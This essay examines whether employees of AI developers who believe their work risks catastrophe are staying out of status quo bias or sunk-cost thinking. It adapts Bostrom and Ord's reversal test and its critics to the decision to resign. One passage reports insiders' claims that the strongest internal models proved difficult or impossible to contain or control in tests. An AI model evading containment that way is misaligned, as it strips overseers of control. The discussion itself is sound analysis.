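# The reversal test and the decision to stay in a job at an AI developer

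## The decision to stay and the two biases that may distort it

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Some of their employees believe their work may contribute to a catastrophe, at worst human extinction, and so have to decide whether to stay. They may stay because it is the right choice, perhaps because their presence reduces the danger or because the danger is smaller than they think. They may also stay because they already work there. It is hard for them to tell which explanation is true, since someone who stays out of habit can usually give the same good reasons as someone who stays on the merits.

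Two checks aim at status quo bias, roughly a tendency to favour the present state because it is the present state. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed that someone who thinks a change in one direction would be bad should also consider a change in the opposite direction and, if that seems bad too, explain why the present position is the best one. A simpler check is to ask, "Would you join today if you were not already here?" This question may also help against the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to carry on with something because of what one has already put into it.

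### Employees who think the work is dangerous

On 28 July 2026 employees of several AI developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the abilities of AI systems might then grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control them. Because competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down deliberately. The software blogger Willison reported 1,324 signatures.

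The 1,324 signatories wanted the means to slow AI development but did not call for a pause, and one of them was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. A person could sign and still think their own company should press on for now, so the signatures don't show that 1,324 people had doubts about their jobs. Some of the personal comments beneath the statement are starker. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", meaning the point at which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, and added that nobody in the race is willing to stop alone. Anyone who believes that and works for one of the competitors needs a reason to stay, though that reason may be a good one.

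Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, or research into making AI systems reliably do what people intend, at Anthropic. In September 2026, replying in public to a colleague who had resigned, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one. The estimate concerns future systems. Hubinger considers the current risks low, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026).

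The figure is not unusual either. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. It was new, however, for a senior employee to say this about their employer's own line of work and stay in the job.

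Two employees who both accept the 10% estimate could rightly make opposite choices about staying, because the decision depends on how much each person's presence raises or lowers that figure. Someone who finds dangerous faults in models before release might lower it a little. Someone who works on capabilities, making models more powerful rather than safer, might raise it, or might change almost nothing if an equally able replacement would start the following month.

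By late November, the doubts had shifted from future systems to existing ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had proved difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

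The sources are anonymous and "many" is not a count, so readers cannot tell from this what share of the staff has such doubts. But the disagreement matters for the decision to stay. An employee who thinks the problem can be fixed has an obvious reason to stay and help fix it. The question of bias is most pressing for an employee who thinks training should stop but spends the week working on it, which is a much more awkward position.

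### Status quo bias

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as "an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". Preferring one's present job therefore counts as status quo bias only if one prefers it because it is the present job. Most people who prefer their present job are not making a mistake. Their colleagues are good, or the research is useful, or they know this job's defects and can only guess at those of the next one. These would still be reasons to prefer the job if it were somebody else's.

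Two engineers at the same AI developer might each receive an offer from a public institute that tests AI models. One compares what she could achieve in each place over the next two years and stays because she concludes that she can do more in her present job. The other looks for flaws in the offer, finds some, and declines. It does not occur to him to examine his present job in the same way. Only the second engineer shows signs of status quo bias, because he scrutinized just one of his two options, though staying may still have been the better choice.

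Fondness is a more difficult case. Bostrom and Ord discuss an experiment in which people mostly kept whichever small gift they had received, and they allow that the recipients may simply have become attached to it. They consider such an attachment "a-rational", a brute fact about a person's feelings, and someone who acts on it need not be making a mistake. An employee who has come to love their team might claim the same excuse.

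The excuse justifies less in a moral decision than it seems to. Bostrom and Ord are concerned with ethical judgments, which should be sound and not just reflect what a person likes. The unhappiness that leaving would cause the employee should be weighed alongside the effects on everybody else. Bostrom and Ord also cite evidence that people systematically overestimate how long their emotional reactions to future events will last, so an employee who expects to miss the team for years may well recover sooner.

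### The sunk-cost effect

A sunk cost is time, money or effort that a person has spent and cannot recover. The sunk-cost effect is continuing with something because of what one has spent on it rather than what it will bring. This is an error because the years an employee has spent in a job are gone whether they stay or leave, so those years cannot favour either option.

A new hire can have status quo bias without any sunk-cost effect. An engineer might join an AI developer expecting to work on safety and learn on her third day that the job is capabilities work. She would have turned down such a job before she joined, but now she stays just because she already works there. Three days of work is too little for almost anyone to feel bound to protect. Her colleague has spent six years on a method for training models and now thinks nobody should use it. He stays because of the sunk-cost effect,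 since he feels that leaving would make those six years a waste.

The sunk-cost effect can also push a person towards a change. Suppose someone outside the industry has studied for two years to get a job at an AI developer, but has come to doubt that it is a good place to work. They may still accept an offer so that the two years are not wasted. The status quo for this person is to stay outside the company, so their past effort favours leaving the status quo.

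Status quo bias and sunk-cost thinking will mostly occur together in long-serving employees, and they may not be fully separate errors. The economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser named status quo bias in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). According to the reference entry *Status quo bias*, they listed sunk-cost thinking among its possible psychological explanations, along with earlier commitments and the wish to avoid regret. An employee can correct for both errors without settling which is at work, but being new to the job protects only against sunk-cost thinking.

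Many things that look like sunk costs are future costs. AI developers pay their staff partly in company shares that vest, meaning the employee comes to own them, only after a set period. At Anthropic the first shares vest after six months, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), and the researcher whose resignation Hubinger answered left two months before that. Losing unvested shares is a future loss that staying would prevent, so taking it into account is not an error of reasoning.

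Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that competition for staff had driven pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who stays for that money while believing the work is dangerous may be open to moral criticism for selfishness, but a test for bias does not detect selfishness. Experience can also be an unbiased reason to stay. The colleague across the desk cannot recover the six years he spent on his method, but if they have made him unusually good at spotting what could go wrong with it, that skill will still be useful next year, and he can properly count it in favour of staying.

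### Possible causes of status quo bias

Bostrom and Ord remark that psychologists do not yet fully understand what causes status quo bias. Loss aversion seems to be a large part of it. *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) builds a theory of choice on the assumption that losses and disadvantages affect preferences more than gains do. Almost any change brings both losses and gains, so a person who gives the losses extra weight will tend to stay put. For an employee of an AI developer, the losses from leaving (salary, colleagues, access to unreleased models) are also much easier to list than the gains, which depend on a job the employee has not yet done.

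The endowment effect is closely related. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) notes that people often demand much more to give up an object than they would pay to acquire it. Its example is an economist who bought wine years ago at about $10 a bottle. A bottle would now fetch $200 at auction, but the economist will neither sell any nor buy more at that price. An employee may likewise demand a great deal to give up a position that they would have made only modest sacrifices to get.

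A person with omission bias prefers a greater harm that comes from not acting to a smaller harm that comes from acting. Bostrom and Ord note that this bias may explain some findings that researchers had attributed to status quo bias. An employee with omission bias might be more troubled by the thought of resigning and causing a safety project to collapse than by the thought of staying while the company builds something disastrous. But staying is hard to classify as an omission, because the employee who stays writes code and runs experiments every working day.

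### Staying as the default

Samuelson and Zeckhauser observed that most real decisions, unlike those in economics textbooks, include a status quo alternative, which means doing nothing or keeping to one's current or previous decision. For an employee, this alternative is staying. Nobody at the company regularly asks employees whether they want to continue, and their salary arrives without their having to renew the choice. To leave, an employee has to write a letter of resignation, set a date, and explain the decision to a manager, to friends, and perhaps to reporters.

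Each of these makes delay easy. There is usually a better date to leave than today, such as after the next model is out or the next shares vest. And because nobody demands a reason for staying, an employee can go for years without stating one and checking whether it still convinces them. Indecision therefore always results in staying. Someone who is evenly torn stays, and so does someone who plans to think it through in a few months. Some of the staff Mills described have presumably not made up their minds whether the problem is fixable, and until they do, they will keep working there, with the same effect on the work as if they had decided to stay.

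None of this shows that any particular person is biased. Bostrom and Ord concede that "it is hard to prove irrationality or bias", and they were writing about experiments, where researchers can compare groups that differ only in what they started with. A single employee has no such comparison group. The employee can test for status quo bias and the sunk-cost effect, but may find neither.

Staying may also be correct. Researchers who remain can change what their employers do. Curi reported that OpenAI's president dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some of the company's researchers openly criticised the group. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, said publicly that companies keep building partly out of fear of "less responsible" competitors. If that fear is well founded, careful people may be right to stay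 at the more careful companies. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view. It judges companies by whether they can notice that their safety efforts are failing and stop, and it argues that every major developer fails this test and that those who join will probably fail it too.

This dispute is about the companies and what one person can do inside them, so an employee's psychology does not resolve it. Even an unbiased employee should think hard about leaving if the forum post is right, while someone who has stayed for years out of pure inertia may have been in the right place if it is wrong.

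## Bostrom and Ord's reversal test

One person can apply Bostrom and Ord's reversal test alone, by answering two questions and then checking whether the answers are consistent. Unlike an experiment, the test needs no comparison groups.

Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test for a dispute in medical ethics over whether it would be good to raise human intelligence if a safe and affordable treatment could do so. Nobody can predict with any confidence what a more intelligent society would be like, and even someone who could might not know whether it was good overall. People have to rely partly on intuition, as they do when they marry or back a major reform. Bostrom and Ord argue that removing a strong bias from such a judgment will sometimes improve it more than collecting further facts.

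Critics of enhancement had argued that cleverer people might grow bored sooner or invent worse weapons, and that if only some people were enhanced, they might oppress the rest. Some critics thought that if everyone were enhanced, nobody would gain, because the advantage of being clever lies in being cleverer than others. Supporters suspected these critics of disliking whatever is new, but the critics could just as easily accuse them of the opposite bias, so the dispute needed a check that did not depend on which side a person was on.

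### Asking about the opposite change

The reversal test applies to someone who thinks that changing a certain quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall. If they think that changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad overall, they need to explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. If they cannot, Bostrom and Ord write, "we have reason to suspect that they suffer from status quo bias".

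In the intelligence case, the opposite question is whether it would be good to safely lower everyone's intelligence. Most people who oppose raising intelligence would also oppose lowering it. They then have to hold that the present level is better than one slightly higher or lower.

A value of this kind is a local optimum, which means it is better than all the values close to it, though a distant value may be better still. On a graph of the goodness of the consequences against average intelligence, the local optima are the peaks of the curve. Almost every other point lies on a slope, where a small change in one direction is a gain and a small change in the other is a loss. Someone who expects a loss in both directions is therefore claiming that average intelligence is now at a peak, which would be quite a coincidence because peaks are rare.

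The argument also implies that anyone who thinks slightly less intelligence would be bad, and has no reason to think the present level is a local optimum, should conclude that slightly more would be good.

The strength of the coincidence argument depends on how the present value came about. The temperature in an office is often near a local optimum because people adjust the thermostat until the complaints stop. Kahane and Savulescu (2015), in *Normal Human Variation*, defend the argument for human capacities on the ground that these have not been adjusted in this way. Evolution, environment and social pressure set their natural levels, and are largely "blind" to what people value. The levels need not be random, and may well be useful, but they are unlikely to be the best ones. A job is more like the office temperature, since most people chose theirs, so the argument is weaker for a job, at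 least until the facts on which the person chose it have changed.

Bostrom and Ord give the example of *Beyond Therapy*, a report in which the US President's Council on Bioethics raised many worries about extending the healthy human lifespan. The council noticed that these worries might equally be reasons to undo some of the past century's gains in lifespan. It said it would not favour that, but also that it did not regard the present lifespan as ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if both longer and shorter lives would be worse, the council still needs to argue why.

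The philosopher Michael Sandel's objection to genetic enhancement may do better on the test. He opposes enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever children they happen to get, and he seems to think that parents already have too much influence over how their children turn out. Someone who wants less parental control than there is now isn't attached to the present amount, so the test gives no reason to suspect status quo bias, though Sandel could still be wrong about parents.

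### Four ways to meet the challenge

People can also pass the test by explaining why they oppose change in both directions. Bostrom and Ord discuss four such explanations and think none works for intelligence, though some work in other cases.

One explanation is that evolution has brought the trait to its best value. This is plausible for the size of the human heart relative to the body, since natural selection would have worked against hearts that were much too large or too small. It is less plausible for intelligence. Our ancestors did not have to read or spend hours on abstract problems. A larger brain used energy when food was scarce, and the birth canal limited the size of a baby's head, but plentiful food and caesarean sections have eased both constraints. Some improvements may also never have evolved because they required several mutations at once. And natural selection favours whatever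 spreads genes, which can include a capacity for cruelty, so the best value for spreading genes may be far from the best for human welfare.

Transition costs are a different sort of explanation, because they can justify keeping the present value even when it is not a local optimum. The United States might be better off with the metric system and still be right not to switch, because the transition costs would be so high. Suppose each extra point of intelligence brought two units of benefit, and any change, whatever its size, carried a transition cost of ten units. A rise of three points would then produce a net loss of four units, and a fall would be worse. Both changes would be bad even though humanity was far from a local optimum. A rise of twenty points, however, would produce a net gain of thirty units.

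Bostrom and Ord expect intelligence to resemble the twenty-point case. Schools might have to rewrite their curricula and governments might want to revise their tax codes, but they would do so once, while the benefits would be permanent. Bostrom and Ord admit that nobody can weigh every such disruption precisely. People have to rely partly on intuition, which status quo bias can also distort, and this is one reason they devised a second test.

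Risk can also justify keeping the status quo. Someone may accept that the present level is probably not the best and still fear that trying to improve it would lead to something much worse. Bostrom and Ord agree that this is a good reason if the possible losses exceed the possible gains when both are weighted by probability. But uncertainty alone does not favour the status quo, because results can also turn out better than anyone expected. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to acquire modern intelligence. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or music. Keeping the status quo is also risky, since a more intelligent population might cope better with pandemics and with threats nobody yet understands. Likewise, an employee who calls resignation risky has to compare its risks with those of staying.

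The fourth explanation comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that we should benefit people who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. On this view there may be no moral reason to create more intelligent people, or to turn ourselves into very different people whose lives would be better. Bostrom and Ord respond by reversing the question again. Almost everyone thinks it would be foolish to eat lead paint and become a little less intelligent. If a small loss of intelligence would be bad for someone, a small gain should be good for them, unless they already have exactly the right amount. A very large gain is harder to judge, because it might replace one person with another. But children change enormously as they grow up, and we do not think that is bad for them.

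*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) extends the test from judgments about consequences to preferences in general, and gives a longer list of reasons that can pass it. A person may keep what they have because they do not know what the alternative would be like, or because deciding takes effort. Nebel, for example, always cycles the same route to a given place, though it may not be the shortest, because working out the best route for each trip would be too much trouble. Nebel also lists reasons that critics of status quo bias would not accept, such as sunk costs or how long something has existed, so having a ready answer to the test does not guarantee that the answer is good.

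Nebel also argues, against those who consider all such attachment irrational, that it can be fully rational to favour valuable things that already exist, so someone might reasonably prefer keeping a good thing to swapping it for a slightly better one. If Nebel is right, a person can pass the test with a reason that exists only because the thing is the status quo.

### The double reversal test

The second test uses an imaginary disaster. A poison that will cause mild brain damage in the whole population has entered the water supply. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other water. Scientists have just developed a safe, affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to cancel the damage. If average intelligence is 100 and the poison would lower it to 90, the therapy keeps it at 100. It seems obvious that people should use the therapy.

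Many years later the poison is about to disappear from the water. The therapy is permanent, so average intelligence will rise to 110 if nobody does anything. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to prevent this, for example by pouring in more poison. An average of 110 is also what the therapy would have produced if the water had never been poisoned. They argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise to 110 in the story, it would also be good to raise it to 110 in the real world, where nobody has poisoned the water.

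The double reversal test is for someone who thinks that both raising and lowering a quantity would be bad. They imagine an outside event that would shift the quantity, and ask whether it would be good to intervene to keep it where it is. If so, they imagine that the event is about to end, and ask whether it would be good to undo the intervention. If not, there is a strong but not conclusive case for making that intervention even if the event never happens.

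"The status quo" can mean the present level of the quantity or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes, and the story separates the two. They usually coincide, so it is hard to tell which one a person is attached to. After the poisoning they differ, because people have to act to keep intelligence at 100 and later have to act again to stop it rising. Someone who cares about the level itself should want to act both times.

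Bostrom and Ord say that the answer to the last question already takes account of all four explanations. If evolution had made 100 the best level, people should want to return to it. If a cleverer society's schools would need new curricula, they would need them however the society became cleverer. The unknown dangers of living at 110 and the worry about turning existing people into different people are also the same however people got there. Anyone who considers all this and would still leave the level at 110 has judged that 110 is better overall.

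Bostrom and Ord consider whether it matters how people come to be more intelligent. People in the story would have had time to get used to the therapy, but Bostrom and Ord doubt that this would make much difference. Direct enhancement, unlike the route in the story, might also set a precedent for further enhancement. They answer this by imagining a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and then a recovery, that leaves intelligence far above its present level. They ask at which step people should have refused the therapy or preserved the brain damage.

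However, pouring poison into a water supply is repugnant whatever level of intelligence is best, and so is brain surgery to make people less clever, the other method Bostrom and Ord mention. A person with omission bias would refuse to do either even if 100 were the ideal level. A fairer version of the test would replace the permanent therapy with a daily pill. When the poison disappeared, people could return to 100 by stopping the pill. If they would still rather keep taking it and live at 110, their preference would be better evidence about which level is best.

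In *Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics* (2009), the philosopher Christian Weidemann accepts that the double reversal test is sometimes useful but thinks it can confuse the issue. For many real proposals, the question people need to answer may be whether the benefits outweigh the transition costs. The story makes that question too easy. Society pays for the therapy to avoid brain damage, and avoiding it is clearly worth the price. By the time the poison disappears, the money has been spent and staying at 110 costs nothing more. Refusing to go back shows that people prefer being at 110, but it does not show that they should have paid to get there from a healthy 100.

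The best reply is that the test answers part of the question. It covers the difficulty of adapting to a new level, where biased intuition is likely to mislead people most, but leaves out the risk and expense of the change itself, which people can often estimate by ordinary means. Bostrom and Ord could set these aside because they stipulated that the therapy was safe and affordable, which nobody can stipulate about a resignation. A version of the test for jobs could therefore show that an employee would be better off elsewhere without showing that the move is worth making.

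### How much the test can show

The reversal test moves the burden of proof to people who reject change in both directions, but Bostrom and Ord do not claim that it always favours change. In many cases those people can meet the burden. For instance, making everyone four inches taller would have no obvious benefit and would cause problems with existing clothes, buildings and cars, so one can reasonably prefer the present height.

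Nebel adds that failing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for status quo bias, and is only fallible evidence of it. A person with excellent reasons may be bad at explaining them, while a biased person who argues well may come up with a sound reason that had nothing to do with their preference. Bostrom and Ord, however, infer that if someone's considered judgment changes after they take the test, bias had affected the earlier judgment. That inference seems hasty, since the person may have met an argument that was new to them or given in to whoever was asking.

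The test also addresses only consequences. Many people accept moral constraints, rules that forbid some acts even when those acts would bring about more good, and Bostrom and Ord say that the test cannot fully address these. An employee who thinks it simply wrong to help build a dangerous technology, whatever difference their help makes, is not claiming that the current state of affairs is better than the nearby alternatives. But people often combine constraints with claims about consequences, which the test can still check.

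The test is weaker for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote. Suppose the best level of intelligence is ten points above the present one. A rise of five points would be an improvement, but a rise of forty might overshoot and leave everyone worse off than before. Someone who opposes both a rise and a fall of forty points need only believe that the best level lies somewhere in that eighty-point range, which would not be much of a coincidence. Very small changes may bring too little benefit to be worth making, so the test is most informative for changes that are large enough to be worthwhile but not so large that they overshoot.

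Some quantities are at a local optimum for a simple logical reason. Bostrom and Ord give the example of a person whose welfare is exactly average for their society. Making that person better or worse off would increase inequality, so someone who cares about equality can object to both changes on that ground without bias.

Birch (2008), a critic of enhancement whom Bostrom and Ord had quoted, makes a broader objection in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*. Birch replies that their test assumes a continuous quantity with better and worse points along it. Raising intelligence might threaten equality, while lowering it might threaten justice, and Birch sees no reason to put these different harms on a single scale.

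The test still applies even though the harms are different. Bathwater can be hot enough to scald or cold enough to make someone shiver. These different harms explain why a temperature somewhere in between is best, but they don't show that the water is at that temperature now. Birch would still need a reason to think that the two harms balance at the present level of intelligence. The objection is stronger where there is no single quantity to raise or lower, as is often the case with jobs. Changing employers may alter a person's influence, their colleagues and the purpose of their work, and it isn't obvious what the opposite of that move would be.

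Bostrom and Ord say in a single sentence that people can apply the test to individual prudential decisions, meaning decisions about one's own interests, but they do not work through an example. They also suggest that a person with more than two options could run the test on each pair in turn.

### Attempts that backfire

Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that Bostrom and Ord should modify their statement of the test and describe its burden of proof more clearly. Clarke also thinks that they overlook one way of meeting that burden, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suppose.

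Bostrom and Ord do not separately list the reply that attempts to change a quantity can backfire. *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring* (Browne and Clarke, 2019) describes how opponents of enhancement can accept that a society of enhanced people would be better than ours and still oppose trying to create one, because they think the attempt would probably go wrong and leave people worse off. Someone who believes this can oppose an attempt to raise intelligence because it would probably fail, and an attempt to lower it because it would probably succeed, without thinking that the present level is best. The example of the safe treatment makes this reply easy to overlook because it assumes that the treatment works. Asking about *attempts* to change a quantity, as well as the change itself, would leave room for the reply.

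The original wording also sets a very high standard by requiring people to explain why changes to the quantity cannot improve matters. Taken literally, that is close to impossible, because they would have to rule out every change that might conceivably help. It would be fairer to require them to show only that change is more likely to do harm than good.

This demand should be adjusted to consider the size of the possible gains and losses as well as their probability, as Bostrom and Ord do when they discuss risk. A change with a 60% chance of a slight loss and a 40% chance of an enormous gain is more likely to harm than to help, but it may still be well worth trying.

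Browne and Clarke conclude that backfiring is a weaker reply than opponents of enhancement tend to think. They describe an imaginary case from the philosopher Nicholas Agar, in which a treatment meant to make a mother more moral increases her empathy. She then steals a dialysis machine from a hospital and sells it on eBay to pay for her child's education. But familiar methods of moral improvement backfire too. People have turned to religion to become better and ended up fighting religious wars. A critic who worries only about the failures of new methods holds them to a stricter standard than old ones, which is close to the fault the reversal test is meant to reveal.

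Browne and Clarke add that people can sometimes undo the damage. Household electricity killed many people before users learned to handle it safely. Controlled trials can catch some failures while few people are exposed. But trials can miss harms that appear only when a whole society adopts a change, and some harms are very hard to reverse, such as those caused by the rabbits and cane toads introduced to Australia. Opponents also tend to choose their examples selectively, citing the planned economies of the communist bloc but not the Marshall Plan, the American programme that helped rebuild Europe after the Second World War.

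A general warning that plans go wrong is therefore a poor answer to the test. A much better answer gives evidence about the particular attempt, including how often similar attempts have failed, how bad the failures were, and whether anyone could reverse them.

### Who should have to prove what

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, in *If and Then* (2007), objects that the test puts the burden of proof on the wrong people. Those who wanted action on global warming first had to produce evidence that the threat was real. Nordmann thinks supporters of enhancement want to skip this stage by describing a speculative future and then requiring anyone unmoved to prove that they aren't biased. He compares this to creationists who say schools should teach their doctrine because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

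Nordmann also accuses Bostrom and Ord of offering a false choice between believing that human nature is already at its best and endorsing enhancement. That charge does not fit their test, because a person can pass it by pointing to transition costs or risk without believing that the present level is best. The test does not apply to people who say they have no idea what enhancement would do, or that more urgent problems deserve their attention. It applies only to those who have already judged that a change in either direction would be bad, and it is reasonable to ask them why.

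The complaint about the burden of proof is harder to dismiss. Hofmann (2017), in *Limits to human enhancement*, argues that the charge of status quo bias reverses this burden, because anyone who claims that a change would be an improvement should show that it would be. The coincidence argument partly meets this burden when a small decrease would clearly be bad and nothing has steered the quantity towards its best value. It gives much less support to a large change or an untried method, whose supporters still need a positive case, which evidence of an opponent's bias does not provide.

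Nordmann admits that the false-choice objection does not apply straightforwardly to the double reversal test, but finds that test even more misguided because it treats a person as a set of separate traits, each of which could be improved without changing the others. Bostrom and Ord can answer that they ask about the overall consequences of a change, including its effects on everything else. This answer works as long as people do consider those effects, which is hard for a change as broad as making a population more intelligent.

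People can also be biased in favour of change. In *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, Hofmann (2020) uses "progress bias" for the various causes of unjustified optimism about science and technology. Hofmann suggests that these may be as strong as status quo bias and proposes a test for them too. The reversal test would not detect progress bias in someone who favours a change, because it applies only to people who reject change in both directions.

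## How to word the test for a decision to stay

An employee who is thinking of resigning is weighing a single change with no obvious opposite. They cannot join a company they already work for, and staying does not come in degrees. The reversal test therefore needs rewording before it fits the decision to stay.

The coincidence argument behind the test does not apply to this decision either. It depends on local optima being rare among the many values of a quantity, but staying and leaving are only two options. Unless they are exactly equal, one must be better, and it would not be surprising if the employee had already chosen it. Even if a company had assigned people to their jobs by tossing a coin, about half of them would be in the better of their two options.

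Bostrom and Ord suggest that someone with several options could apply the test to them in pairs, but their example still involves an amount that can be raised or lowered, which resigning does not. They imagine that an enhancement will go on sale and ask whether a policy that increased inequality would be an improvement. Anyone who says no, and also rejects a policy that would reduce inequality, has to explain why the present amount of redistribution is right.

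For a two-way choice, people usually swap the options, imagining that the alternative is the status quo and the present situation is the change. *Reversal test*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as related to the reversal test but separate from it. Its examples are a person who imagines already living in the city they might move to, and an investor who asks whether they would buy an asset they already own. Other writers use the name more loosely. *Seeing status quo bias* uses "the reversal test" to mean imagining a world in which clients normally meet their attorneys online, and asking how many would then want to meet in person.

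Swapping relies on a different argument. If someone prefers whichever option they imagine they already have, then having it is affecting their preference, and they should ask why. There may be a good reason, such as the trouble of moving.

Nobody seems to have published a version of either method for jobs at AI developers. The uses listed on the EA Forum page are in areas such as memory enhancement and ageing research. The wordings below are adaptations, and only the ones about amounts of work are reversal tests in Bostrom and Ord's strict sense.

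### The original choice as evidence

Most employees chose their jobs, which is some evidence that the jobs were good for them. The strength of that evidence today depends on what has changed since. Bostrom and Ord set four conditions for trusting that evolution has found the best value of a human trait, and each has a rough counterpart for a job.

The job should be much the same as when the employee took it, and the alternatives should be roughly those they turned down. The employee should also have looked at more than one offer and picked the job for reasons they still care about. Someone who joined for the salary and has since begun to worry about human extinction may have chosen well, but by a standard they no longer use.

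Jobs at AI developers are unlikely to meet all four conditions for long. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives an example in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the safety of highly capable AI. In spring 2024 several senior staff left, reportedly in part because the team had not received that access, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. A researcher who had joined OpenAI to work on that team no longer has the job they chose. The alternatives have changed too, and 80,000 Hours says there are now many more promising ways to reduce the risks from outside the companies.

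This evidence can fade within a few years. Suppose, for illustration, that an employee had an 80% chance of picking the better of two options when they joined, and that each year brings a one-in-four chance of a change so large that the old comparison becomes worthless, leaving them with even odds. After three years, there is only a 42% chance that no such change has happened, and the chance that they are in the better option has fallen to about 63%. That still favours the job, but weakly. An employee who has seriously compared the job with a rival offer since joining can count the years from that comparison instead.

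### More of the same work, or less

A strict reversal test needs a quantity, and most jobs contain several. Two are fairly easy to ask about:

> With your total hours unchanged, would it be better for the world if you did somewhat more capabilities work, or somewhat less?

> Would it be better for the world if the company had one more person like you, or one fewer?

Someone who thinks that more and less would both be worse has to explain why the present amount is best. These wordings isolate the effect of the work because nobody in the scenario has to resign, so the salary, the farewells and the fear of regret do not affect the answer.

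An employee who answers "somewhat less" has shown no attachment to the present amount of capabilities work, but they should be able to explain why they haven't reduced it. If they really did ask for less and their manager refused, it is reasonable to answer that they accept the present mix in order to do the rest of the job.

"Neither" can also be correct, because of diminishing returns. Suppose four people at a company look for dangerous faults in models before release. The fourth adds ten units of safety a year, but a fifth would add only four, because the others already catch most of the faults. Either of these two could add six units a year at another organisation. Losing the fourth person would therefore reduce safety by four units overall, and hiring a fifth would reduce it by two, so four is the right number. In general, a team is the right size when its last member does more good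 there than they would elsewhere and the next recruit would do less.

Diminishing returns only show that a best team size exists, though. The employee still needs a reason to think that the team is at that size, and companies do not set team sizes mainly to minimise the risk of catastrophe. It is easier to believe that a small team is at its best size. One person is a quarter of a team of four, so adding or removing one is a large step, and it would be no great coincidence if the best size lay between three and five. In a department of four hundred, an employee who is sure that both 399 and 401 would be worse has much more to explain, and the honest answer might be that one person more or fewer would make almost no difference.

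These questions are easy to word badly. It is easy to answer "more" to "Should you do more safety work or less?" because the question leaves out what the extra hours would displace. "Should you do only capabilities work, or none?" offers only two extremes, and the best amount could easily lie between them. "Should AI progress be faster or slower?" is about the whole world's work, and an employee can want slower progress and still think, perhaps rightly, that their own share of the work does no harm.

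"Capabilities work" is a broad label. 80,000 Hours judged in 2024 that building ever larger models did the most to speed up the arrival of transformative AI, and that refining finished models or building products on them did less. That ranking may have changed, so employees should name their own task in the question.

"One fewer person like you" has to mean one fewer after the company has finished hiring. Otherwise employees will picture an identical replacement and conclude that nothing would change. 80,000 Hours doubts even the prediction that nothing would change, because whoever got the offer would probably do the job better than the runner-up, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent.

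### Whether you would join today

The short form of the entry question, "Would you join today if you were not already here?", does not specify where the person is instead. Someone who imagines being out of work with no other offers will say yes too readily. Someone who imagines a comfortable job elsewhere may say no just because moving is a nuisance. A longer wording avoids both problems:

> Suppose you were between jobs, with all the knowledge and skills you have now. The company offers you your present role at your present pay, and your other real options are open too. Would you accept?

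This wording treats every option as a fresh start, so the present job gets no credit for being the one already held. It also leaves out switching costs, which are real, so answering "no" is not yet a sufficient reason to resign.

Managers have used the question for decades. Peter Drucker, a writer on management, wanted companies to ask it about everything they did. O'Reilly's *If we did not do this already, would we go into it* gives a version that asks whether we would, "knowing what we know, go into it now". If the answer was no, companies had to ask what to do next. According to Dialogue Review, Drucker wanted them to act rather than study the matter further. Claremont Graduate University (2025) extends the question from companies to a person's own life and work.

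Drucker's impatience suits a company with fifty products better than a person with one job, because a company that drops a good product by mistake still has forty-nine others. Even for companies, Drucker reserved automatic abandonment for particular cases, such as a product that people defend by saying it still has a few years of life. In other cases, a manager who answers "no" might repair the product instead, and an employee might likewise ask for a different role.

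Julia Galef offers a status quo bias test in her book *The Scout Mindset*. According to Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef’s ‘The Scout Mindset’* (2022), someone considering a change of career, home or partner should imagine having already made it, then ask whether they would actively choose their real situation. If not, Galef takes this as a sign that the situation appeals to them less for its merits than because it is the status quo. Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* gives a shorter version, in which people ask whether they would choose their situation over the alternatives they are considering if it were not the status quo.

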